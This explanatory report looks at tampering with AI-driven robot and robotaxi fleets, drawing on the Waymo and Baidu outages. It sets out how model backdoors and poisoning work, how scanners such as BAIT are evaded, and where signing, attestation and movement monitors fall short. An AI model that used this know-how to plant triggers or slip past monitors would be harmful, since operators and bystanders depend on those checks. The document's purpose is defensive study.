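Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's utilities regulator, states that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and agents took longer to reply, so some cars waited at intersections. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

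Under the regulator's definition, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that it can't be certain help was always necessary. In more than 96% of them, the car ended up driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, instead reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It seems to have counted stops as cars, since 1,593 stops among 829 cars would average nearly two per car. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentage.

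The delays affected emergency services. SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The surge in requests also slowed the company's hotline for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

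The cars could usually handle the dark signals. They crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so the weakness was in the system for answering their requests. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University thought regulators needed to control how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

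The cars were cautious, and those that waited were probably doing what their designers intended. But a car stopped in a traffic lane can endanger other people, even when stopping protects its own passengers. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't complete its trip. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to that definition. He questions whether a vehicle that simply pauses while it waits for help should qualify.

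An attacker could cause more disruption than a power cut. In the power cut, the cars' software was sound, and the cause ended when the electricity came back. An intruder could choose rush hour, and the fault would remain until somebody replaced the altered software. Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should shorten the hour that passed between the surge and the suspension. The alert would not detect tampering if the altered model no longer sent such requests.

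### Why one altered model can fail everywhere at once

Sixty robots running the same model share its faults, while sixty drivers have different habits and make mistakes at different times. If each driver independently has a 1% chance of making a serious error on any given day, the group averages 0.6 errors a day. The chance that ten or more drivers make one on the same day is less than one in a billion.

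Now suppose the robots' shared model has a fault that appears on 1% of days and makes all sixty fail together. The average is still 0.6 errors a day, so a report listing only the average would show no difference. First-aiders, repair crews and the supervisor can deal with one error at a time, but sixty at once would overwhelm them.

Human errors are not fully independent. Drivers who took the same faulty training course may make the same mistake, and everyone watching the screens that Stuxnet falsified was misled. A shared model also does not always fail everywhere at once. A backdoor triggered by a sticker affects only the robots that detect the sticker, while one triggered by a date, or by a phrase in an order sent to the whole fleet, can make all the robots misbehave together.

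Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, China, show how quickly a shared problem can spread. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of them stopped in the road, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers were stuck for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. Police said nobody was hurt, though Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions. Caixin also puts the local fleet at more than 1,000 vehicles, so most may have kept working.

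A lost connection most likely caused the stoppage. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes it to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which made each car stop where it was. Baidu has not confirmed this. It had still not published the cause when it quietly resumed service in some outlying districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the account is right, the cars' driving models may have been working properly. A whole fleet can fail at once when anything its vehicles share fails, including a remote server.

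The passengers also depended heavily on the few people left in the system. FintecDaily quotes one who saw an on-screen message that help would come within five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. 凤凰网科技 reports that others could not get effective help through the button or the car's telephone and had to rely on traffic police.

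Companies already treat a fault in one car as a fault in all of them. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes how Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 and issued a software update after one of its robotaxis drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. No one would retrain 4,000 human drivers because one of them had misjudged a flooded road. Waymo's cars share software, so the company can use one update to repair them all, though restoring a whole fleet after tampering has its own difficulties. In this case the first repair was not enough, because another Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta.

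### What automation prevents

Automation carries these risks, but it also prevents injuries on ordinary days. Its surest benefit is keeping people away from danger. If a robot inspecting a tank of toxic gas fails completely, no inspector is poisoned. The warehouse gets only part of this benefit, because it removes sixty drivers from the aisles but still needs people to restock shelves and repair machines.

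Human operators also make dangerous mistakes, and even their successes can be hard to verify. In 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an operator at the town's water plant had watched an intruder raise the level of a caustic chemical and immediately reversed the change. The case became a standard example of an alert person stopping an attack. Later accounts disputed that there was an intruder, and a former city official attributed the change to an employee's error.

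People can also fail to act on what they notice, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026 when they let a suspicious test continue. Operators can be threatened or bribed. Automation leaves fewer people for an attacker to target this way, but it gives some of those who remain, such as a technician with access to the update server, far more influence.

Some robotaxis also have good published safety records. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, which found about 65% fewer crashes. Waymo reports 94% fewer accidents with serious injuries. Critics doubt some of these claims, and Tesla's record is worse, so the benefit doesn't extend to every company.

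These figures describe fleets that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with, and they come mostly from ordinary driving. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writes that the cars handle normal road conditions very well but get into trouble when something unexpected happens. One tried to drive past a police roadblock that was moving slowly along a California freeway. Hogan had never heard of such a roadblock when he first came across one while driving, but common sense told him to slow down and stay behind the police.

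A rough calculation shows how large an attack would have to be to cancel the benefit. Suppose forklift drivers injure two people a year in the warehouse, and robots would injure 65% fewer, or 0.7. The robots then prevent 1.3 injuries a year. If p is the yearly chance of a successful attack and k is the number of people it injures, the robots are still safer on average as long as:

p × k < 1.3

If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, the attack would have to injure 130 people to cancel the benefit, which is probably more people than work within the robots' reach. If the chance is 10%, injuring 13 people would be enough. The injury rates here are invented, the 65% figure comes from cars, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of an attack.

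The owner can also keep some of the protection operators provide without bringing back all sixty drivers. Two trained attendants in the aisles could hear a straining motor, compare a robot's movements with its status screen and press a stop button without waiting for the remote supervisor. The attendants would be at risk from the robots and would need regular practice to stay useful.

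## How tampering can be detected

Warehouse attendants could notice a robot moving incorrectly, but the owner would rather find an altered model before the robot moves anything. The simplest check is to confirm that the model file on the robot is still the one the manufacturer released.

### Checksums and signatures

A checksum, or hash, is a short number that a program calculates from the whole contents of a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, whether the file contains a page of instructions or 14 gigabytes of weights. If an intruder alters a single weight, about half the bits change. The chance that an altered file gives the original checksum by accident is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The owner can therefore detect any change to a stored model without understanding what the change does.

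A checksum is useless if the intruder can replace it too. Someone who controls the update server could swap the model and publish a new checksum beside it. Model signing prevents this with a pair of keys:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the released model)

result = Verify(public key, hash of the received model, signature)

*Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a framework for signing software, reduces the content to a short hash and then signs the hash. The manufacturer keeps the private key, and each robot holds the public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. An intruder could still replace the file on the server, but the robots would reject the replacement.

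The private key then becomes worth stealing. Sigstore can instead tie a signature to the developer's login and record it in a public log. An intruder with a stolen login could sign an altered model, but somebody who reads the log could notice an entry that the developer never made. The robots should also check version numbers, because an old model with a known fault still has a valid signature.

### The use of model signing in 2026

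In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a library for signing models, developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation reports that it has also built the signature format into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. These accounts come from organisations that promote the format, and a site that supports signatures may still host many unsigned models.

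Signing also reveals tampering only if someone checks the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers load models, reports that producers sign their models, but that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Some software checks signatures automatically, but only in the parts of a system that the operator has labelled for it. A robot manufacturer could avoid this weakness by building the check into the start-up software, so that no robot runs an unsigned model.

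The signature has to cover the whole package. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that developers often sign only some items, such as the weights, and leave out settings files and templates (the text that the software wraps around each request). The attack in that paper uses the unsigned files. Signing everything and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but this is rare on open model-sharing sites. In the warehouse, the signature would also have to cover any adapters and the standing instructions. Memory is even harder to protect, because the robots legitimately change it with every task, so no fixed signature can cover it.

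### Attestation

Attestation provides evidence of what a machine has loaded, which can differ from what is in storage. In a typical design, a security chip on the robot's computer records a hash of each program and model file as it loads, and later software cannot rewrite this record. The operator's server sends the robot a new random number. The chip returns the number and the record, signed with a key that never leaves the chip, and the server compares the record with the values it expects. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an old answer.

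This would help against the false repairs that Makris warned of in Unitree's robots, because an infected program can falsify its own status report but can't sign a false record with the chip's key.

Attestation is harder when the robot runs a converted copy of the model. If the manufacturer signs 16-bit weights and the robot converts them to 8-bit ones, the hash of the running weights won't match the signed file, even if nobody has tampered with them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". For a known conversion, the manufacturer can close the gap by producing and signing the 8-bit version itself. The same paper cites Sharif's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, for attestation that runs from a model's training data to its outputs. The proposal has not been adopted as a standard.

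Neither a signature nor an attestation record made at start-up reveals a bit flipped later in working memory, because the stored file and the record stay the same. To detect such a change, the robot could hash the loaded weights again at intervals. Hashing 14 gigabytes of weights at 2 gigabytes per second would take seven seconds, and a model that produces 20 outputs a second would produce 140 before the check finished. Frequent checks would also compete with the model for access to memory.

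### Models poisoned before signing

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it. If the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the signed file already contains the backdoor. Every copy then passes the file check, and attestation correctly confirms that the robot is running the poisoned model. OpenSSF acknowledges a related problem on model-sharing sites, where nothing indicates that an uploaded model matches what its developer intended during training.

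Malware scanners don't detect backdoors in a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes these backdoors from malicious code in a model file, which can run as soon as someone loads the file. Scanners are the first defence against malicious code, but a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers that the model has learned, so it contains no code for a scanner to find.

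Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers filter their training data and keep auditable records of where it came from. Filters can fail, as the Phantom Transfer experiments showed, but if someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the developer can use the records to find every model trained on it.

### The arithmetic of behavioural tests

Testers can also try to set off a backdoor by giving the model many inputs. Suppose the trigger consists of two tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000², or 2.5 billion, possible pairs. The chance that a million random tests include the right one is:

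P = 1 − (1 − 1/2,500,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.0004

Testers would need about 1.7 billion random tests for an even chance of finding a two-token trigger. If a task planner can answer 1,000 requests a second, trying every pair takes 29 days, which is expensive but possible. A third token raises the number of combinations to 125 trillion and the time to nearly 4,000 years. For a model that moves an arm directly, each test might need a 30-second simulation, so the two-token search would take one simulator about 2,400 years. If the trigger is an object, testers can't list all the possible shapes, colours and positions.

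This calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, but real backdoors are often less precise. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave backdoored language models random fragments of their triggers. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, and sensitivity showed no clear pattern by size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses.

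The MuTRAP backdoor for robot planners is a useful comparison because its trigger words were two tokens long. Al Nahian and colleagues measured a 2.5% success rate for their optimised triggers. If each nonsense word independently had the same chance of setting off MuTRAP's harmful plan, testing 100 of them would expose the backdoor with a probability of 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. The 2.5% rate comes from GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, and the tester would have to put each word where the trigger normally goes. But a few hundred such tests take very little effort, so an operator has no good reason to skip them.

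An attacker can make such tests less useful by training the backdoor on contrasting examples, so that inputs that merely resemble the trigger don't activate it. Testers also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it occurs, which is hard with a robot that often fails its tasks anyway.

### BAIT: searching for the attacker's output

A scanner can look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself instead of guessing the trigger. *BAIT*, a 2025 security conference paper by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, describes a way to search for the output the attacker planted. This works because training a model to produce one fixed sentence makes each word of that sentence strongly predict the next, even when the trigger is absent.

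BAIT takes about 20 ordinary prompts and adds the same first token to the model's answer to each. It then averages the probabilities that the model gives to the next token across all the prompts, picks a likely one and continues. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. Each resulting sentence gets a score:

Q = the average probability of its second and later tokens

Suppose an attacker has trained the warehouse's planner to answer "Open the gripper now". Once BAIT supplies "Open", the model might give the next three words average probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. Q is then 0.97, above the threshold of 0.9, so BAIT flags the model. An ordinary planner would continue "Open" differently for different prompts, so its score would be much lower.

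Picking the most likely token at each step sometimes fails to recover the planted sentence. In one backdoored model, that sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. But "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "have", while the most likely word after "are" had a probability of only 0.17. When the model is moderately uncertain, BAIT therefore looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens before choosing.

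Shen and colleagues tested 153 language models. In the main comparison of 122, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model, judging by the rates for each group. A scan took 13 minutes on average, but models with large vocabularies take longer because BAIT tries every token as a starting point. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, and it assumes that the attacker planted one fixed output.

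Shen and colleagues also attacked their own method by mixing pieces of the planted sentence into ordinary training answers, which weakened the link between the sentence's words. When poisoned and mixed examples each made up 20% of the training data, BAIT's score fell to 0.89 and it missed the backdoor. But the attack also damaged the model enough that an operator would probably notice. The model's score on ordinary tasks fell to 67% of its original value, and it produced the planted output without the trigger about one time in ten.

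### The Trigger in the Haystack: searching for memorised examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, start from a different weakness. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in their tests memorised poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then collects 510 outputs under different settings. Many of these outputs repeat training examples, including the trigger.
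2. It finds pieces of text that recur across the outputs.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and scores the effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The attention term is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, and a trigger usually reduces it. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The three Greek letters weight the three terms, and the candidate with the lowest total is the most suspicious.

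The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that made a model write insecure code. In the fixed-sentence test, it flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, so the results may not carry over to backdoors built to evade the scanner.

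They also ran BAIT on some of the same models and found lower detection rates than its developers had reported. On three model families, BAIT's rates were 43%, 77% and 92%, compared with 67%, 83% and 100% for their own scanner. On a fourth family, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than the listed groups of 6 and 12, so the comparison is approximate. A method's detection rate on its developers' test models is a poor predictor of its rate on other models.

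Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs the model's files, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have. It also works best on a fixed trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter, which had no fixed wording. Only one of 512 outputs related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it.

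Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers defined by meaning when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by message length.

### Scanning robot planners with several triggers

Al Nahian and colleagues argue that MuTRAP would be harder for both scanners to find because it can have up to 20 triggers. Such scanners look for one strong link between a trigger and an output. If an attacker divides 200 poisoned examples among 20 triggers, each trigger appears in only ten examples, so the model may memorise each trigger less firmly and repeat it less often.

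This reasoning is plausible for the search through memorised examples but weaker for BAIT, which looks for the planted output rather than the trigger. If all 20 triggers lead to the same knife plan, BAIT still has only one output to find. Al Nahian and colleagues didn't run either scanner on MuTRAP, and they leave a formal study of defences to later work. Finding one trigger is also enough to reject a model. The extra triggers matter more if an operator blocks the word that investigators found and keeps using the model, because the other 19 would still work.

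The paper's appendix describes other defences. One is to hide parts of each request and check how the output changes, which can reveal a word with too much influence. With many triggers, the operator might have to do this for every request, which would take a lot of computing. Another is to remove a backdoor by suppressing suspicious parts of a network. MuTRAP's backdoor is in a soft prompt of only a few hundred thousand numbers, so suppressing some of them could also ruin the robot's ordinary plans. The shared model has no backdoor by itself, so the operator should scan it with each robot's soft prompt loaded.

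Neither scanner is a ready-made test for the warehouse's model, because both search text. A vision-language-action model produces movements and may respond to an object that can't be written as a string of tokens.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical search can find some backdoors. Their first construction uses digital signatures, as model signing does. The attacker adds a hidden check to a classifier, which activates the backdoor only if small details of the input contain a valid signature made with the attacker's private key. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, and cryptographers believe that no efficient program can do that. The altered classifier therefore behaves like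 the original on every input the tester can realistically produce.

That proof covers testers who can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Someone who examined the model's internals might find the part that checks signatures. A second construction remains undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. This construction applies only to certain methods that learn from randomly chosen features of the data.

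The theorem rules out a test that finds every possible backdoor, but ordinary backdoors may still be detectable. An attacker who plants documents on the internet doesn't control the random numbers in a developer's training run, and backdoors learned from examples often leave memorised text in the model and respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on backdoors whose activation rule reaches the model only through examples labelled as containing the trigger or not. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the training fails and the attacker gets no working backdoor. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The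 attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which are the hardest thing for a real operator to obtain. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The result also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly. File checks reveal any change made after the manufacturer signs the weights, but neither they nor the proof covers an insider who edits the weights before then.

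### Monitoring the robot's movements

Operators who can't rule out a backdoor can still monitor the system and try to detect and block harmful behaviour during use. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control. It is designed for situations where nobody may ever be certain of a model's integrity.

One kind of monitor compares the movement that the model ordered with the movement that separate sensors measured:

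error = |measured position − ordered position|

The alarm threshold must limit false alarms while still detecting dangerous deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the monitor takes 20 readings a second from each of the sixty robots, a threshold of three standard deviations produces about 11,700 false alarms an hour, because 0.27% of ordinary readings exceed it. A threshold of five standard deviations produces two or three an hour. If one standard deviation is 0.2 degrees, the higher threshold is 1 degree, or about 1.4 cm at the end of an 80 cm arm, so the monitor would still detect most dangerous deviations.

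Comparing the model's orders with the arm's movements can reveal altered control software but not a tampered model, because the arm carries out the model's harmful order accurately. The monitor therefore also needs limits that don't come from the model, such as closed aisles, permitted speeds, and places where the gripper may open.

Records from the whole fleet can expose tampering. Suppose the robots handle 12,000 boxes a day and normally drop 1% of them, or 120, with ordinary variation of about 11. If tampering raises the rate to 1.5%, they drop 180, and the owner would notice within a day. A single robot that handles 200 boxes would drop three instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance.

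This kind of monitoring cannot detect a backdoor with a rare trigger until the first harmful act. If the trigger is a sticker that first appears on day 200, the records from the first 199 days show only normal movements. When the sticker appears, the monitor can react only after the harmful movement starts. A box takes a quarter of a second to fall 30 cm onto someone's head, which is less time than the remote supervisor needs to react.

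Researchers have tried monitors that judge behaviour more broadly. Al Nahian and colleagues describe one that checks whether a robot's plan matches its explanation, and another that uses a video model to look for a list of known bad behaviours. They note that anomaly detection has reduced the success of specific attacks but doesn't generalise well, and that the video method detects harm without preventing it.

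The table matches each kind of tampering with the checks that can find it.

| Tampering | Checksum or signature | Attestation | Tests and trigger searches | Monitoring of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file swapped or edited after signing | Yes | Yes, if it covers the model | Obvious damage and some backdoors | Once the robot breaks a known limit |
| Adapter, soft prompt or standing instructions changed | Only if the signature covers them | Only if it covers them | Sometimes, if testers load the changed part | Once the robot breaks a known limit |
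| False entry added to memory | No, because memory changes normally | No | Only if testers use the robot's current memory | Once the robot breaks a known limit |
| Backdoor learned before signing | No | No | Sometimes; best with a fixed trigger and output | At the first harmful act, if it breaks a known limit |
| Sabotage before signing | No | No | Yes, if performance falls noticeably | Yes, through records from the whole fleet |
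| Bit flipped in working memory | No | Only if the robot hashes the loaded weights again | A collapse, but rarely a one-bit backdoor | A collapse, or a broken limit |
| Running software altered | Yes, if the signature covers it | Yes, if the change was there at start-up | Only if tests run on the affected robot | Yes, if separate sensors measure the movement |

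## Stopping and restoring a tampered system, and the duties the law imposes

Once an alarm or an attendant has identified a malfunctioning machine, someone has to stop it. The obvious way is to cut the power, which is safe for some machines and dangerous for others.

### Why switching off is not always safe

| Machine | What can happen if someone cuts all power | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse arm | The brakes hold the joints, but a suction gripper may drop its box | Motors off, joints braked, gripper still holding the load |
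| Car in traffic | The car loses its driving computer and stops in a lane, or leaves it | Parked away from traffic with its hazard lights on |
| Chemical reactor | The cooling pump stops while the reaction goes on giving off heat | Feed closed, cooling running, excess pressure released |
| Ventilator | A patient who cannot breathe unaided gets no air | Regular breaths at fixed settings, an alarm sounding, and staff at the bedside with a hand-squeezed bag |

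A stopped robot arm can still hurt a worker it has pinned against a shelf, because its brakes hold it in place, so people nearby need a way to release the brakes by hand. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which will apply from January 2027, requires an emergency stop to end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". It exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The regulation also requires that a machine not drop or throw what it is holding.

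For the reactor, a short calculation gives the time available. Suppose it holds 5,000 kg of liquid, each kilogram needs 2 kilojoules to warm by 1°C, and the reaction gives off 200 kilowatts. Without cooling, the temperature rises by:

200 / (5,000 × 2) = 0.02°C per second, or 1.2°C per minute

If the liquid becomes dangerous 50°C above its normal temperature, operators have about 42 minutes to act, and in practice less, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. A patient without air has only a few minutes.

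Some equipment in the car, the reactor and the ventilator must keep working until people are safe. If an intruder has altered the main controller, keeping that equipment working requires a protected backup controller like the one in the Simplex design.

### Stopping and restoring the warehouse robots

Suppose an attendant sees one of the sixty robot arms swing a box over a colleague's head without slowing down. All sixty run the same model, so the owner should stop the whole fleet.

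The stop order has to reach the motors without passing through the model or the software that runs it. A wired button can do this by opening the safety controller's switch. The remote supervisor needs a separate link, and the safest design stops the robots whenever the signal is lost. For example, each safety controller checks for a signed radio signal every half-second and cuts the motors' power when none arrives. An intruder who jams the link then only stops the robots. The Machinery Regulation requires a similar automatic stop for remote-controlled machinery. It also requires that releasing an emergency stop only permit a restart, not cause one.

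Next, the owner disconnects the robots from the update server, the internet and one another, and blocks every account that can reach them. This has to come before any repair, because an intruder who still has access can alter the restored model.

The robots' computers should stay on while the motors are off, because a restart would erase evidence that exists only in working memory. Investigators need copies of that memory and of the stored files and logs. If copying one robot takes 13 minutes, copying all sixty in turn takes 13 hours. The owner might copy five, including the one that misbehaved, and keep those five out of service. CISA and its partners advise operators to log an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of users and other machines. Investigators can then tell whether the model or somebody with a stolen password gave an order.

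The owner then checks the signature of a clean copy that has been offline since the manufacturer released it, and installs that copy. The owner must replace the adapters, instructions, running software and firmware as well as the weights, and the robots must rebuild their memory of the aisles from scratch. An engineer should also compare the safety controllers' limits with a written record, in case the intruder widened them.

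CISA and its partners recommend testing an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in production. Suppose one restored robot moves 1,000 boxes in a closed aisle without a dangerous movement. A standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate of such movements at 3 divided by the number of trials:

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

At that rate, a fleet that moves 12,000 boxes a day could still make 36 dangerous movements. The robots should therefore return in groups, at first with nobody in the aisles. After 12,000 boxes without a dangerous movement, the same rule gives at most about three a day. People could then return while the robots run at reduced speed. Like any test without the trigger, these runs would not reveal a backdoor.

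To keep work going in the meantime, CISA and its partners recommend falling back to conventional automation or manual work, which in the warehouse would mean pallet trucks and people who still know how to drive them. Owners should also add steps for attacks on the AI, and for its failure, to their incident response plans. They should record a known good state so that staff can recognise when to restore from a backup. For contracts, the agencies advise asking whether a product can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud, since a robot that needs that access to move cannot work while it is isolated. They also advise specifying when the operator can switch off the product's AI features, though all of this guidance is voluntary.

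### When the backup or the update channel is compromised

If investigators cannot tell when the tampering began, the owner should ignore the local backups and go back to the manufacturer's signed release.

If somebody poisoned the model before the manufacturer signed it, restoring the signed release won't help. The manufacturer can look for a version it trained before the poisoned data arrived, or remove that data and retrain. Both require records of which data went into each version. Further training on clean data is a poor substitute because backdoors such as INFUSE can survive it. Until a clean model exists, the warehouse can use another supplier's model or simpler automation without a learned model. If an older version is clean but has known faults, the owner could run it at a lower speed.

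If an intruder compromises the update channel, the manufacturer loses its fastest way of delivering the repair. The robots can still reject the intruder's updates by checking their signatures, unless the intruder also has the manufacturer's private signing key. In that case, the manufacturer must first make the robots reject that key, and it cannot safely sign that instruction with the same key. A manufacturer can prepare by keeping a second key offline, used only to replace the first.

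Otherwise, technicians must visit each machine. One technician spending 20 minutes on each robot would need 20 hours for the warehouse. At the same rate, a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis would take more than 1,300 hours, not counting travel. A company that could previously repair every car overnight with one update may not have enough technicians for this work.

### Recovery after the attack on Polish energy sites

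On 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather, intruders attacked Poland's energy sector. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, describes damage at 30 or more wind and solar farms. The intruders targeted ordinary controllers and computers, but repairing them raised the same problems that repairing a tampered robot fleet would.

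The farms kept generating electricity, but their grid operators lost remote control. At most of them, the intruders loaded corrupted firmware onto the controller that links the site to the grid operator, and the controller then restarted endlessly. At others, they deleted all the controller's files. They also reset communication devices, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses. CERT Polska concluded that these last steps were meant to delay recovery.

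Such substations normally have no staff. If each repair takes a crew half a day and four crews are available, thirty sites take nearly four working days, provided that the crews have spare parts. Controllers that do not verify new firmware can be permanently damaged, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, so response plans should allow for devices that no longer work. Some of the Polish controllers could check the signature on new firmware, but none of those had the check switched on. Even if it had been on, the check might have failed, because a flaw allowed intruders to bypass it.

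The intruders also attacked a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software blocked the program meant to destroy the plant's data. CERT Polska found suspicious activity there from as early as March, though it could not confirm that the same intruders were responsible. Backups made after March would therefore need checking before anyone relied on them.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, was disrupted more severely. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how an intruder stopped its industrial controllers and locked them with a password. This shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's water. The operators reset the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

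The reset also erased the controllers' logs, and Siemens, which made the controllers, confirmed that nobody could recover the logs. The operators had started the repair at about 7:30 a.m., but the intruder remained in the network until about 10:10 and might have been able to undo their work during that time. The operators had good reason to put speed first, because so many people depended on the plant in winter. But they did not know that they were under attack, and the plant at first blamed the stoppage on contractors who were doing maintenance that day.

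CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the other attacks. Its investigation took more than three months, partly because so much evidence was gone. A wind farm's router provided one useful record, a list of logins that survived when the intruder reset the router. The intruder had used that router to enter a grid operator's private mobile network. A controller at the heating plant was connected to that network and still had its default password, and it gave access to the plant's other equipment.

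The plant's firewall had withstood several login attempts, but the intruder got in through the mobile link. A warehouse owner who unplugs the main internet connection could likewise miss a mobile modem that a robot maker installed for maintenance.

### Rules against tampering in force and pending

Several of the strongest European rules on tampering do not yet apply in full. The table gives their status on 4 December 2026.

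| Rule | What it covers | Provision on tampering | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Annex III, sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected hardware and software, with exceptions that include cars and medical devices | Annex I, Part I, on unauthorised changes to programs, commands and settings | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 |
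| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Article 15 | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products; separate route for machinery |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Road vehicles in countries that apply them | Paragraph 7.3.7 of Regulation 155 and 7.2.1.1 of Regulation 156 | In force; all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 |
| ISO 10218, 2025 edition | Industrial robots and their installation | Cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety | Published; voluntary |

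Until 20 January 2027, the Machinery Directive of 2006 governs new robots. It requires controls to withstand outside influences but does not mention deliberate attacks. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that machines placed on the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale. A robot delivered to the warehouse this December therefore does not have to meet the new regulation.

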